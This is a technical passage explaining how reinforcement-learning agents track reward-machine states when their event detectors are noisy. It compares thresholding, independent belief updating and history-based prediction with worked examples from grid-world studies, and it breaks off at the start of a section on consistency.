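P(σ) = ∏ pₗ (for every l in σ) × ∏ (1 − pₗ) (for every l not in σ)

When the coffee sensor fires and the office sensor does not, the probability is 0.6513 that coffee is true and 0.0001 that office is true. The label {coffee}, which means that coffee is true and office is false, then has probability 0.6513 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.651.

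The product assumes that, given the readings, the propositions are independent of one another. In OfficeWorld they are not, because no cell contains both coffee and an office. The discrepancy is negligible while one sensor is silent, but not when both fire at once:

| Label | Product formula | Correct probability on this grid |
|---|---|---|
| {coffee, office} | 0.31 | 0 |
| {coffee} | 0.34 | 0.49 |
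| {office} | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| {} | 0.18 | 0.26 |

In the machine that Parac and colleagues use, the label {coffee, office} leads directly from u₀ to the accepting state. When both sensors fire, an agent without coffee would therefore put a 31% probability on having just finished the task. These sensors fire together only about once in 2,700 readings, so the damage is small here, but it grows with less accurate sensors and longer episodes.

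Suppose glare hides the colour of a traffic light, and the detector gives red and green a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying these probabilities as if the colours were independent assigns 0.25 each to red alone, green alone, both and neither. An edge that requires "green and not red" then has a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. An edge that tests only for red is unaffected, because the probability of red is still 0.5.

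Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the product excludes "both" only if the probability of red or of green is exactly 0. Neurosymbolic learning combines neural networks that recognise symbols with logical rules about those symbols. They prove that training a network with independent outputs to respect such a rule pushes it towards certainty about some symbols even when it has no evidence. In the example, the network becomes certain that one of the two lights is off.

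Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute how much the independence assumption matters. They tested the traffic light example with images of handwritten digits in place of the lamps, and argue that the earlier analysis does not reflect how people normally use these systems. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the trouble arises when a wrong reading of the inputs still produces correct answers, which cannot happen in this test. In their own test, a network saw two digits, each 0 or 1, and learned only from whether they differed. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere gives the same answers. All 20 networks with independent outputs got the answers right, but 11 of them had learned the swap and were highly confident in it. A network with one output for each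 pair of digits gave probability 0.5 to each of the two possible readings, but only with a special training objective. Dropping independence is therefore necessary in such cases but not sufficient.

The 2025 reply's point about partial observability matters more for reward machines. If the input fully determines the propositions, a perfect detector gives each one a probability of 0 or 1, and the product of these probabilities is exact. If something blocks a self-driving car's view, the true joint distribution is generally not a product of separate probabilities for each proposition. The independence assumption therefore tends to fail when the agent most needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

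The remedy is a detector that returns a probability for each whole label, and Li and colleagues' framework allows this. OfficeWorld has eight propositions, which gives 256 conceivable labels, but only nine can occur if no cell holds more than one proposition.

### Calibration, precision and recall

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, the proposition should hold on 70% of the occasions when the detector returns 0.7. The Gold Mining detector is not calibrated on its own map. If the robot digs once in every cell, all four cells rated 0.8 yield gold, while the cells rated 0.6 and 0.3 yield none. The ratings add up to 4.1 pieces of gold, close to the actual 4, so the detector is almost right on average even though every rating above 0 differs from the actual frequency of gold in the cells with that rating.

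A calibrated detector can still be useless. A detector that takes no reading and returns 2/108 as the probability of coffee in every cell is calibrated for an agent that visits all cells equally often. It would not be calibrated under a policy that visits the coffee cells more or less often than that.

Researchers more often report precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall (the same as sensitivity), the share of true occurrences that the detector finds. Precision gives the probability that a detection is correct, 65% for the coffee sensor, but only at the base rate in the test data. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) formally defines precision as dependent on the distribution that supplies the test data.

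Precision and recall also do not count true negatives, the times when a sensor is correctly silent. A sensor with 198 correct detections, 106 false alarms and 2 misses has the same precision and recall whether it has 100 true negatives or 10,494. However, the probability that coffee is present when the sensor is silent is 2% in the first case and 0.02% in the second. Both measures also treat all detections alike. With a cut-off of 0.5, the gold detector has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 over one dig per cell, but these figures do not show that it is wrong about one particular cell every time.

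Li and colleagues used precision and recall only to confirm that their detectors were unreliable on key propositions, such as crossing on red. Parac and colleagues report only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, for the trained classifiers in one of their experiments. Their office classifier averaged 0.72. A score of 0.72 is compatible with a precision anywhere from 56% to 100%, so it gives little indication of how likely a detection is to be correct.

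A confusion matrix contains more information because it gives, for each true class, the share of cases that the detector assigns to every class. Combined with the base rates, these shares give a probability for each class by Bayes' rule. The classes can be whole labels, so the matrix can handle mutually exclusive colours. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses such matrices to analyse systems that must meet formal requirements, and finds that maximising recall is not always best. One reason may be that lowering a detector's cut-off to catch more cases also produces more false alarms. In the Coffee machine, a single false alarm for a decoration is enough to put the agent's estimate in the rejecting state if the agent takes it as fact.

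## What happens when the detector's verdict is taken as fact

The simplest way to use an unreliable detector is to turn its probabilities into a plain yes or no and run the reward machine as if the answers were certain. This is thresholding, which Li and colleagues call Naive. The agent keeps a single estimate of the machine state, written û, which starts at u₀. At every step it goes through the same routine:

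1. The detector returns a probability for each proposition.
2. The agent puts a proposition into the estimated label σ̂ if its probability is above a cut-off, often 0.5.
3. The machine's transition function gives the next estimate: û becomes δᵤ(û, σ̂).
4. The policy chooses an action from û and what the agent observes.

Once the label is fixed, its probability is ignored, so a detection at 0.51 has the same effect on û as one at 0.99. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter a lot. In the OfficeWorld example, both sensors are 99% accurate, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the agent accepts every report of coffee (65% likely to be correct) and rejects every report of the office (48%), even when it is at the office. This does no harm in the Coffee task, because the true machine still gives the reward and ends the episode at the office. In a task that continued after the office, û would never get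 past that stage.

### Choosing a cut-off

A sensor that either fires or stays silent produces only two probabilities, so only the cut-off's position relative to those two values matters. Parac and colleagues tested this on the Coffee task with noisy sensors for coffee, office and decorations, where 80% of detections were correct. Their agents did well with a cut-off of 0.7 but learned nothing with a cut-off of 0.9, because no detection reached 0.9 and every event dropped out of the traces. The agents also had to learn the reward machine from these traces, which they could not do without events.

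The result at 0.7 is good even though one detection in five is false. This is because coffee is so rare that a sensor with this record raises a false alarm only about once in 200 readings in cells without coffee, and most trips to the coffee machine are much shorter than that. The experiment therefore shows that thresholding is sensitive to the cut-off, but not that it does badly with a suitable one. A trained classifier that returns many different probabilities would also fail more gradually than a two-valued sensor as the cut-off rises.

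In principle, the cut-off should depend on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let F be the loss from accepting a false event and M the loss from rejecting a real one. Accepting is better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M). If F is nine times M, the cut-off is 0.9, which would again block every event with the sensors in the experiment. The formula applies to each reading separately, but an agent that rejects every reading never finishes the task. M therefore has to include the loss from never getting credit for the event, which is hard to know in advance.

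### Why a single error lasts

Suppose the agent walks straight from (4, 6) to the office without fetching coffee, and the coffee sensor gives one false alarm on the way:

| Step | Cell | True label | Estimated label | True machine state | û |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | {} | {} | u₀ | u₀ |
| 1 | (4, 5) | {} | {coffee} | u₀ | u₁ |
| 2 | (4, 4) | {office} | {office} | u₀ | accepting |

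The one wrong label estimate makes û wrong from then on, because an empty label leaves the machine in its current state and no label leads from u₁ back to u₀. As Li and colleagues point out, each estimate is computed from the one before, so an error carries over into all later estimates. Here the agent receives no reward at the office, and its estimate is that the task is over.

If false alarms occur independently on 1% of steps, the chance that at least one advances û wrongly is 63% over 100 steps and more than 99% over 500. Keeping it below 5% over 100 steps would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step, twenty times lower. If the agent has no coffee during those 100 steps, the sensor is wrong on an average of 1% of them, while û is wrong on about 37%.

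Some machines have edges that can correct a wrong û. In the cookie example, pressing the button again replaces the cookie and returns the machine to "a cookie in one of the two rooms", whatever û was before. But a wrong û may keep the agent from pressing the button. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) describes a corridor version with the button at one end and the cookie at the other. If a false label indicates that the agent has already pressed the button, the agent goes to the other end and stays there, trying to reach a cookie that does not exist.

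### Skipped work and repeated work

A false positive can make the agent skip a subtask, as in the walk above, and lose the whole reward, while a false negative usually makes it repeat one. If each reading of the coffee sensor has an independent 1% chance of a miss, the agent needs an average of 1.01 readings at the coffee machine.

A miss is more serious when trying again does not help. If a detector never recognises a particular coffee machine, an agent that keeps returning to it gets no credit for the rest of the episode. The agent also gets no credit if the detector misses an event that can occur only once, such as picking up a parcel that then disappears from the shelf.

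A miss can also advance the machine, because some edges require a proposition to be absent. If the detector misses a cookie in the green room, the label is the same as for an empty room, and û moves to "a cookie in the blue room". Whether an error triggers an edge therefore matters more than whether it is a false positive or a miss, though false positives trigger edges more often.

### Trained agents under label noise

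Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such errors hurt agents trained with perfect labels. ("Intelligence" is meant in the military sense, as in their example of a small drone that has to confirm that a wanted person is in a building.) They used QRM to train ten agents for each of two grid worlds, and gave each agent a correct handmade reward machine. QRM learns a separate set of action values for each machine state and updates every set at each step. Without noise, all the agents succeeded in every test episode.

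Nodari and Cerutti then altered each label with a fixed probability, the noise level. To alter a label, they replaced one of its propositions with a random one from the vocabulary, or removed it if the random choice was the same proposition. Each agent played 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps at each noise level.

The worlds share a map of three rooms and a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in:

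- In Cookie World, the agent has to press the button, find the cookie and eat it.
- In Symbol World, it reads an instruction in one room, such as "symbol a, north room", and must then collect that symbol. Some instructions allow either room. A wrong symbol ends the episode with a reward of −1.
- Keys World, which Nodari added in the thesis, has two locked doors between the agent and its goal. The agent has to find two keys and can carry only one at a time.

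The table gives the average success rates. The Keys World figures are for ten agents trained with reward shaping, because without it only one agent learned a usable policy.

| Noise level | Cookie World | Keys World | Symbol World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 82.5% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 98.0% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 50.4% | 96.6% |
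| 40% | 53.1% | 35.4% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 20.8% | 92.9% |

Successful agents also took longer at 50% noise, with the average rising from 36 to 45 steps in Cookie World and from 65 to 96 in Keys World. Reward shaping helped little, reducing the failure rate at 50% noise in Cookie World only from 55% to 51%.

Most altered labels do no harm. An episode in Cookie World takes about 36 steps, so at 1% noise about 30% of episodes should contain an altered label, yet only 1.7% fail. About one alteration in 20 is therefore harmful. If that share stays constant and each harmful alteration ruins the episode, the failure rate should be 16% at 10% noise and 58% at 50% noise, close to the measured 15.8% and 54.8%. Rare, independent errors that ruin the episode thus explain the Cookie World results quite well. For Keys World, the same calculation gives 64% at 50% noise, well below the measured 79%,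 perhaps because agents that lose time are exposed to more noise.

In Cookie World, one harmful label error can occur in the hallway, where the label contains only the hallway's number. If noise replaces that number with the green room's, the label becomes the one for a green room without a cookie. The machine then moves to the state "a cookie in the blue room", although the agent has not looked in either room.

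Symbol World looks robust because noise has almost no effect once the machine has registered the instruction. But if noise makes the machine register a different valid instruction, the agent goes to the wrong symbol and fails, even if there is no more noise. Every failure in Symbol World ended at a wrong symbol, after about as many steps as a success.

The rules of Symbol World are simple enough to predict how often this happens. The instruction label has three propositions (the room number, the symbol and the direction), and the vocabulary has 13, so there are 39 equally likely alterations. Four of them produce another valid instruction, two by changing the symbol and two by changing the direction. On average, one of these four is harmless, for example when "either room" becomes "north room", so three of the 39 lead to failure. This assumes that an agent wrongly told "either room" picks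 the right one half the time. Most of the other alterations produce a label that matches no instruction, and the agent gets another reading at its next step. At 50% noise, the predicted failure rate is 7.0%, and the agents failed 7.1% of the time.

Nodari also tested noise that only removes propositions. With half of all labels affected, the Cookie World agents failed about 12% of the time, compared with 55% when the noise usually replaced a true proposition with a false one. A replacement causes both a false negative and a false positive, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects, but it is consistent with the expectation that an agent can make up for most missed events.

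Both studies use random noise that affects each label independently. A real detector that always fails in the same place could do much less or much more damage, depending on whether the agent's route passes through it. The policies also stayed fixed during the tests, so the agents could not adapt to the noise.

### Noise during training

Some weaker evidence on agents that learn with noisy labels comes from Andro Erdelez's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Reward Machines: Effects of Noisy Labelling Functions in Complex Grid Environments in Reinforcement Learning*. Erdelez trained six algorithms with noise levels from 0% to 90%: Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine states, Q-learning with counterfactual experiences, and a hierarchical method, each with and without reward shaping. Each algorithm ran 60 times for 100,000 steps.

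Besides OfficeWorld, Erdelez used a grid based on *The Lord of the Rings*. In its hardest task, the agent has to destroy a ring in a volcano, free a companion with a prison key and then leave, while avoiding orcs. Without noise, counterfactual experiences led to the best policy. At 10% noise, the scores of all algorithms that had learned the task fell steeply. The hierarchical method with reward shaping fell the most, by about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is optimal. Counterfactual experiences still gave the best results at almost all noise levels, although each wrong label enters the training data once for every machine state.

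In one of the thesis's examples, the agent reaches the key, but the noisy label reports an orc and the episode ends as a failure, so the agent tries the ring first in the next episode. Such misreadings cannot explain the whole loss. Noise affects only cells where an event really happens, and it produces an orc label one time in six. At 10% noise, a route through the five necessary events therefore has only about an 8% chance of a false orc. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the effect of wrong labels on learning.

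The reward machine also uses the altered labels to reward the agent, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the agent completed the real task. In the tests with several tasks, some scores reached 1.2 even though the optimum was supposed to be 1, a discrepancy Erdelez attributes to updated software.

### When the agent benefits from errors

A learning agent may start to seek out a detector's mistakes. False alarms give it a reason to go to a particular place if they are more likely there, but not if they are equally likely everywhere.

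In a hypothetical example, a detector always mistakes a poster for a coffee machine. The poster is 2 steps from the start, the real coffee machine is 10 steps from the start, and both are 5 steps from the office. The discount factor is 0.9. What the agent learns depends on where its rewards come from.

If the detector also decides the reward, the agent earns 1 at the office after either detour. The route past the poster is worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the real one 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, so the poster route is optimal for the reward the agent receives. More training only makes the agent choose it more reliably, and the training score doesn't reveal the error. Missed detections can create an equally strong incentive. If a detector overlooks decorations in one corridor, the agent can take a short cut through them without a penalty.

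If the detector feeds only the policy's input and the rewards are true, the poster route earns 0, but Q-learning on the cell and û may not learn to avoid it. Suppose the two routes join in the last cell before the office. On both routes û is u₁ there, so the agent stores a single value, p, the share of arrivals with real coffee. Q-learning passes this value back along both routes, which gives 0.9⁶ × p for the poster and 0.9¹⁴ × p for the coffee machine. As long as exploration occasionally brings real coffee and p stays above 0, the estimated value of the poster route is 2.3 times as high.

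With the true rewards, this problem can at least be detected and fixed. The agent's average reward in training is low, and a policy that also remembers its route can separate the two cases, as can a method that scores each route by the rewards of complete episodes. Memory does not guarantee this in practice. Li and colleagues' thresholded mining robot kept a record of where it had dug and trained on true rewards, but it still typically took pyrite to the depot.

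True rewards can also teach an agent to avoid errors. In Colour Matching, the thresholded agents learned to solve the task even though they estimated the machine state poorly on trajectories from a random policy. Li and colleagues attribute their success to driving closer to the pillars.

### When thresholding is good enough

If errors are independent, the probability that one spoils an episode is roughly the error rate per step times the share of errors that trigger an edge times the length of the episode, provided the result is far below 1. For Cookie World at 1% noise, this is 0.01 × 0.05 × 36, or about 0.02. The probability is small for a short task with a very accurate detector, and a policy that takes one definite machine state as input is simpler than one that has to handle probabilities.

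If the errors are independent, the agent can also require two detections in a row before it accepts an event. With a 1% false-alarm rate, this lowers the chance of a false advance over 100 steps from 63% to about 1%, but the agent must stay a second step at the real coffee machine. It does not help with the poster or the pyrite, where the errors are not independent.

Thresholding can work even with a poor estimate if the error leads the agent to do something useful. In Li and colleagues' Kitchen task, the one-in-three chance that a chore is already done is below the cut-off, so û treats every chore as unfinished. This is often wrong, but it gives the robot a reason to enter the kitchen and look, and the thresholded agents learned the task correctly. In Traffic Light, the same rule makes a car that reverses through the intersection treat the light as not red, and the thresholded agents often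 ran the red light.

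## Tracking a belief over machine states one step at a time

Thresholding converts the detector's probability into a label and discards the probability. An agent can instead keep the probability and use it to update a belief over machine states, which replaces the single estimate û. The simplest method is what Li and colleagues call independent belief updating (IBU). The update needs only the machine and the detector's latest output, so the agent does not have to know how its environment works. The same detector can also be used with any other machine that has the same propositions.

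### The update

Let b(u) be the current belief in machine state u, and let P(σ) be the probability that the detector gives to label σ at this step. The new belief in machine state u′ is

b′(u′) = Σ P(σ) b(u),

where the sum runs over all pairs of u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. The probability in each machine state flows along the outgoing edges, and each edge carries a share equal to the probability of the labels that trigger it.

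For the Coffee task, let c, o and d be the detector's probabilities for coffee, office and decoration. If the propositions are independent at each step, the shares are:

| From | To u₀ | To u₁ | To accepting | To rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | (1 − c)(1 − d) | c(1 − o)(1 − d) | c × o × (1 − d) | d |
| u₁ | 0 | (1 − o)(1 − d) | o(1 − d) | d |

The two terminal states keep the probability they already have. One update takes a few multiplications regardless of the environment's size, while the exact update over pairs of cells and machine states takes about 23,000.

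Parac and colleagues work through the first move of the short Coffee episode, from (4, 6) to the coffee machine at (3, 6). They leave decorations out, so d = 0. The coffee sensor fires, so c = 0.6513, and the office sensor does not, so o = 0.0001.

| | u₀ | u₁ | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the move | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Belief after the move | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 | 0 |

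The new belief in u₀ is 0.9998 × (1 − 0.6513) = 0.3486. The belief in u₁ was already slightly above 0 before the move because Parac and colleagues also apply the update to the reading in the starting cell. With a cut-off of 0.5, thresholding would have set û to u₁ and discarded the 35% chance that there was no coffee.

The policy then takes the whole belief as an input. Parać and colleagues feed it to a neural network together with the environment state. In 2024, they stored action values in a table, so they truncated each probability to a fixed number of decimals to keep the table small. In Gold Mining, Li and colleagues compute each action's value in every machine state, then average that action's values across the states, weighted by the belief.

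### One fact, many readings

The word "independent" in the method's name refers to time as well as to the propositions. Each reading counts as a new chance for the event to happen, whatever the agent read before. In Gold Mining this goes wrong as soon as the robot digs twice in one place. Li and colleagues take the cell with an estimate of 0.3. After k digs there, the belief in u₁ is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

| Digs in the same cell | Belief under IBU | Correct belief |
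|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because either every dig in this cell yields gold or none does. The formula 1 − 0.7ᵏ is correct for k digs in k different cells, each with its own 0.3 chance of gold. IBU gives the same belief in both cases because it does not track which cell each reading came from.

The error makes digging in place look attractive. Suppose the robot has dug once in the pyrite cell rated 0.6. If it walks to the rightmost column and digs there, it gets gold and its belief rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. If it instead digs twice more in the same cell, its belief rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94, although it still has no gold. Each move also carries a penalty of 0.02, while digging carries none. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the robot with this update did dig repeatedly in the same places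 before it left for the depot, although it trained on true rewards.

Parac and colleagues describe the same problem in the Coffee task. After its first move, the agent walks into the wall twice, so it stays at (3, 6) and receives the same reading each time. The belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, even though, as they point out, the agent has learned nothing new in these two steps.

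That is true if the sensor's error repeats for as long as the agent stays in the cell. If the sensor instead makes a fresh, independent error at each reading, a second detection is strong evidence, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of coffee by 99 for every detection:

| Detections in the same cell | IBU | Correct if the error repeats | Correct if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
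| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.9999 |

So IBU is overconfident in one case and underconfident in the other. It is correct if the event occurs independently at each step, as when an angler has a 30% chance of catching a fish with every cast. Li and colleagues trace the method partly to Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), whose planner explicitly assumed that the propositions in a state are drawn at random, independently each time.

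### Readings that contradict each other

Independent errors do more damage when the readings disagree. Suppose a machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if a certain fact holds, and no edge leads back. The fact never changes, its prior probability is 0.3, and the sensor is 90% accurate whether or not the fact holds. The agent gets a positive reading, then a negative one.

By Bayes' rule, the positive reading raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. The negative reading is equally strong evidence in the other direction, so the correct probability returns to 0.3.

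IBU turns each reading into a probability separately, starting from the prior of 0.3 both times. The positive reading gives 0.79 and the negative reading gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) = 0.045. The update then treats these as two chances for the machine to move, and the belief in u₁ becomes

1 − (1 − 0.79)(1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.80.

The negative reading has therefore raised the belief slightly instead of lowering it. Four more negative readings would raise it to 0.84, although the correct probability would be below 0.0001. Even an agent that gets only negative readings has a belief above one half after 15 of them.

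This happens because the edge into u₁ is one-way, so probability enters u₁ at every step and cannot leave. The cookie machine has edges that lead back, so pressing the button again corrects a wrong belief, just as it corrects a wrong û.

### Why a better detector is not enough

In these examples the detector judges each reading on its own. A detector that uses the whole history could do better, so Li and colleagues ask whether the best possible detector would make the update exact. They call a method consistent if, with some detector, it returns the exact belief over machine states after every history.

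If the environment is an MDP, IBU is consistent. A perfect detector gives probability 1 to the true label at each step, so the belief starts with certainty in u₀ and follows the true machine state from there. In POMDPs this fails, and one counterexample is enough to prove it:

1. The world is in state s₀ or s₁ with equal probability and never changes. Proposition A holds only in s₀. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when A holds, and no edge leaves u₁.
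2. At each step the agent receives, with equal probability, either a blank observation or one that reveals the state.
3. Suppose the first two observations are blank. The machine has read its first label by then, and the exact belief in u₁ is 0.5. A consistent method has to return this value.
4. The third observation reveals that the state is s₁. A has never held, so the exact belief in u₁ is now 0.
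5. The update can only add probability to u₁. The belief there is still at least 0.5, whatever the detector returns.

The same thing happens in the simplified Traffic Light example. When the car sees that the light is not red, its belief that it crossed on red should drop from 0.36 to about 0.06, but under IBU the belief cannot fall below 0.36.

A detector with access to the history can prevent the inflation in Gold Mining, where the belief never has to fall, by returning 0.3 for the first dig in a cell and 0 for every later dig there. But these numbers are no longer the probability of gold, and they suit only this machine. Suppose a different task requires two pieces of gold. After two digs in the cell rated 0.3, the robot has two pieces with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.7. After the first dig, the belief in "one piece" is 0.3. To move all of it to "two pieces", the detector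 must return 1 for the second dig. That output would also move the other 0.7 from "no gold" to "one piece", but the robot cannot have exactly one piece after two digs in the same cell. No single number works for both machine states, because the second dig yields gold exactly when the first one did.

### Counting each location once

The simplest fix is to update the belief only the first time the agent takes a reading in a given place. Li and colleagues do this in Gold Mining. The robot remembers which of the six doubtful cells it has dug in, and digging in the same cell again doesn't change the belief. With this rule, the robot learned to dig in several different cells before going to the depot, which does improve its chances if it has only the estimates to rely on.

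The rule is right if later readings only repeat the first, but it discards any new information they contain. In the illustration with two conflicting readings, the belief would stay at 0.79.

Verginis and colleagues use the later readings to update a stored map of probabilities by Bayes' rule. A negative reading can therefore undo a positive one, and the stored value in the illustration goes from 0.3 to 0.79 and back to 0.3. They run the machine on the most probable label for each location instead of computing a belief over machine states from the map, so their method is still thresholding, but with better inputs.

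The agent could also compute a belief from the map. For a machine that changes state after a single event, the probability that it has done so is 1 − ∏(1 − pₓ), where the product runs over the different locations x the agent has visited and pₓ is the latest stored probability for each. The agent would recompute the belief whenever the map changed, so it could fall as well as rise. For tasks with several stages, the agent would also have to remember its route, because the order of events matters.

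This form of Bayes' rule assumes that sensor errors are independent. If a poster causes a false detection every time, three detections raise the stored probability from 0.65 to 0.9999, which is further from the truth than the 0.96 under IBU. An agent has to know whether its sensor's errors repeat to choose between ignoring later readings and combining them.

Both repairs also need a way to recognise when two readings concern the same fact. On a grid, the cell's coordinates are enough. OfficeWorld has 108 cells and eight propositions, so the map has 864 entries. In a continuous environment, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position, and two camera images are almost never identical. Almost every reading therefore counts as new, and the count-once rule reduces to IBU. Parac and colleagues say the method of Verginis and colleagues is hard to use in continuous spaces because it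 needs to track repeated visits.

Dividing the space into cells helps only if the cells match the facts. If they are too small, several cells cover one deposit of gold and the belief inflates again. If they are too large, two separate deposits count as one and the agent gets no credit for trying the second. Some facts have no location, such as whether the dishes in the Kitchen task are clean. A rule that counts each cell once would count the dishes again in every new cell of the foyer the robot enters. After nine cells, the belief that they are clean would rise from 1/3 to 1 − (2/3)⁹ = 0.97. Other facts, such as the colour of a traffic light, can change while the location stays the same, so a second reading should count. Li and colleagues conclude that the approach does not scale to infinite state spaces, where readings in similar states can depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

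A cruder approach is to update the belief less often. Li and colleagues report that Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023) apply the independent update to temporal-logic tasks only at certain intervals. This slows the inflation, but the belief still drifts towards 1 when the fact is permanent.

### When the update does little harm

Parac and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their method but use the update anyway, reporting that the inflated beliefs had "minimal practical impact" in their experiments. Li and colleagues prefer to train a recurrent network to predict the belief, but this requires perfect labels during training, which an agent whose labels are always noisy does not have.

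This is plausible for most of their experiments, because their sensors give probabilities close to 0 or 1 most of the time. Even at the highest noise level in the main tests, where 80% of coffee detections are correct, the coffee sensor is 99.5% accurate. When it detects no coffee, the probability of coffee is about 0.00009. Over 500 such steps, the maximum length of a Coffee episode, this adds up to a belief of only 4%. In the Kitchen task, by contrast, the detector returns a probability of 1/3 for each chore at every step in the foyer. The belief that a given chore is done reaches 70% after three steps, and the agent often never enters the kitchen.

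The agent's route also matters. An agent that has learned the Coffee task passes the coffee machine once, so it rarely reads the same cell several times in a row. If it does linger after a detection, the inflation usually pushes the belief towards the truth, because four detections in five are correct at this noise level. IBU also works in Li and colleagues' Traffic Light task, where the agent learns to face the light and wait for green. A car that reverses through the intersection takes only one doubtful reading. IBU cannot correct the resulting belief later, but the policy does not need it to, because a belief of roughly a third in having run a red light is enough to make reversing unattractive.

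However, Parac and colleagues do not measure the harm directly, because they never compare IBU with a corrected belief in the same task. In their main tests, only the sensor for the first required event is noisy (or the coffee and mail sensors, in the task with both), so false progress can build up in only one part of the machine. Thresholding at 0.7, a crude method, also did well on the Coffee task with three noisy sensors, so success in that setting is weak evidence that the beliefs are accurate.

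Two additional experiments are less reassuring. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, agents with the correct handmade machine did worse than agents with a learned one, because small probabilities of having finished the task accumulated and could end episodes early. In the other experiment, linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the random sensors. Such a classifier always gives the same output for the same observation, so its errors repeat in the same places. Agents using these classifiers settled on suboptimal policies, even with the correct machine. The office and decoration classifiers were also poor, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from counting the same error many times.

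## Predicting the machine state from the whole history, and how the methods compare

IBU keeps only its latest belief, so it cannot account for two readings having come from the same cell. Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) replaces the step-by-step update with a trained model that takes all of the agent's observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each machine state. The policy uses these probabilities as an input. The probability of a machine state can fall again if a later observation shows that an earlier estimate was wrong.

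### Training the predictor

Li and colleagues leave the type of model open. It could be a classifier that takes the outputs of an existing detector and corrects for the dependence between them, or a single network that works from the raw observations. They use recurrent networks, although a Transformer would also work, as Li and colleagues note on their poster. The running summary that such a network carries from step to step is its hidden state. The training is ordinary supervised learning:

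1. The agent plays an episode in a simulator, which uses the true labelling function L to record the true machine state uₜ at every step.
2. The network reads the history one step at a time, updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each machine state.
3. The loss at each step is −log of the probability that the network gave to uₜ, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.
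4. Once training is over, the agent no longer needs L. It runs the network on its own observations and passes the output to the policy.

This loss is lower on average for accurate probabilities than for confident guesses. Suppose a car in Traffic Light has reversed through the intersection, and the light was red in 36% of such histories. If the network returns q as the probability of a violation, its average loss is −0.36 ln q − 0.64 ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.36, where it is 0.65, and rises to 1.66 at q = 0.01.

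The hidden state can also store facts that a belief over machine states leaves out, such as how long ago the car crossed. The network needs this information to revise its estimate when the car observes the light again.

### The 2022 version and its theorem

Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as Reward Machine State Modelling. They trained a belief network g to minimise the average of −log g(uₜ | hₜ) over the histories that the current policy produced, and simultaneously trained a policy network to maximise the expected return from the true rewards.

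They prove that the two networks together act optimally and that g returns the exact belief, under three assumptions:

- Both networks are large enough to represent the solution.
- Each has reached the global optimum of its own objective.
- The policy gives every feasible trajectory a probability above 0.

The proof uses Gibbs' inequality, which implies that the average log loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. In an MDP, the exact belief assigns probability 1 to the true machine state, so the policy has the same information as if it could see that state.

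The theorem offers little practical assurance. Training a neural network seldom reaches a global optimum, and the theorem's assumptions conflict with one another. A policy that gives every feasible trajectory some chance of occurring must sometimes take every available action, so it can be optimal only if no action is ever worse than another. In a POMDP, the policy also receives the whole history, and the proof that it is optimal relies only on its being able to ignore the belief, so that part of the theorem would hold even if g returned random numbers.

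The experiments were more informative because their policies received only the current observation and the belief, so any information they needed from the past had to come through the belief. After 25 million steps in Traffic Light and 10 million in Kitchen, agents with the trained belief network did about as well as agents that could see the true machine state. Thresholding failed completely in Traffic Light, as did IBU in Kitchen.

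Li and colleagues also varied the size of the detector's errors in an early version of Gold Mining. Thresholding worked well when errors were small but failed once a single cell fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. IBU did poorly overall, and the rule that counts each cell only once was much more robust.

### The 2024 networks

Li and colleagues presented the method under its present name at NeurIPS 2024. In this version, they trained the predictor before the policy, on episodes from an agent acting at random, and gave the policy its own memory.

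In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the predictor encodes the observation with two hidden layers of 64 units, combines it with the past in a recurrent layer with 64 units of memory, and outputs the probabilities through a linear layer. The policy is a separate network with a similar encoder and recurrent layer, and it also takes the belief as input.

In Colour Matching, the predictor first estimates the propositions at each step. Two recurrent layers then combine these estimates with the encoded observations to predict the machine state. This design can learn from both the true labels and the true machine states, and Li and colleagues found that it worked well with limited data. The detectors for thresholding and IBU have no memory in this task, because the robot can observe nearly everything needed to determine the current label.

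### Consistency

The consistency test that IBU fails in POMDPs asks only for some detector that makes a method's belief exact. Li and colleagues apply it to all three methods:

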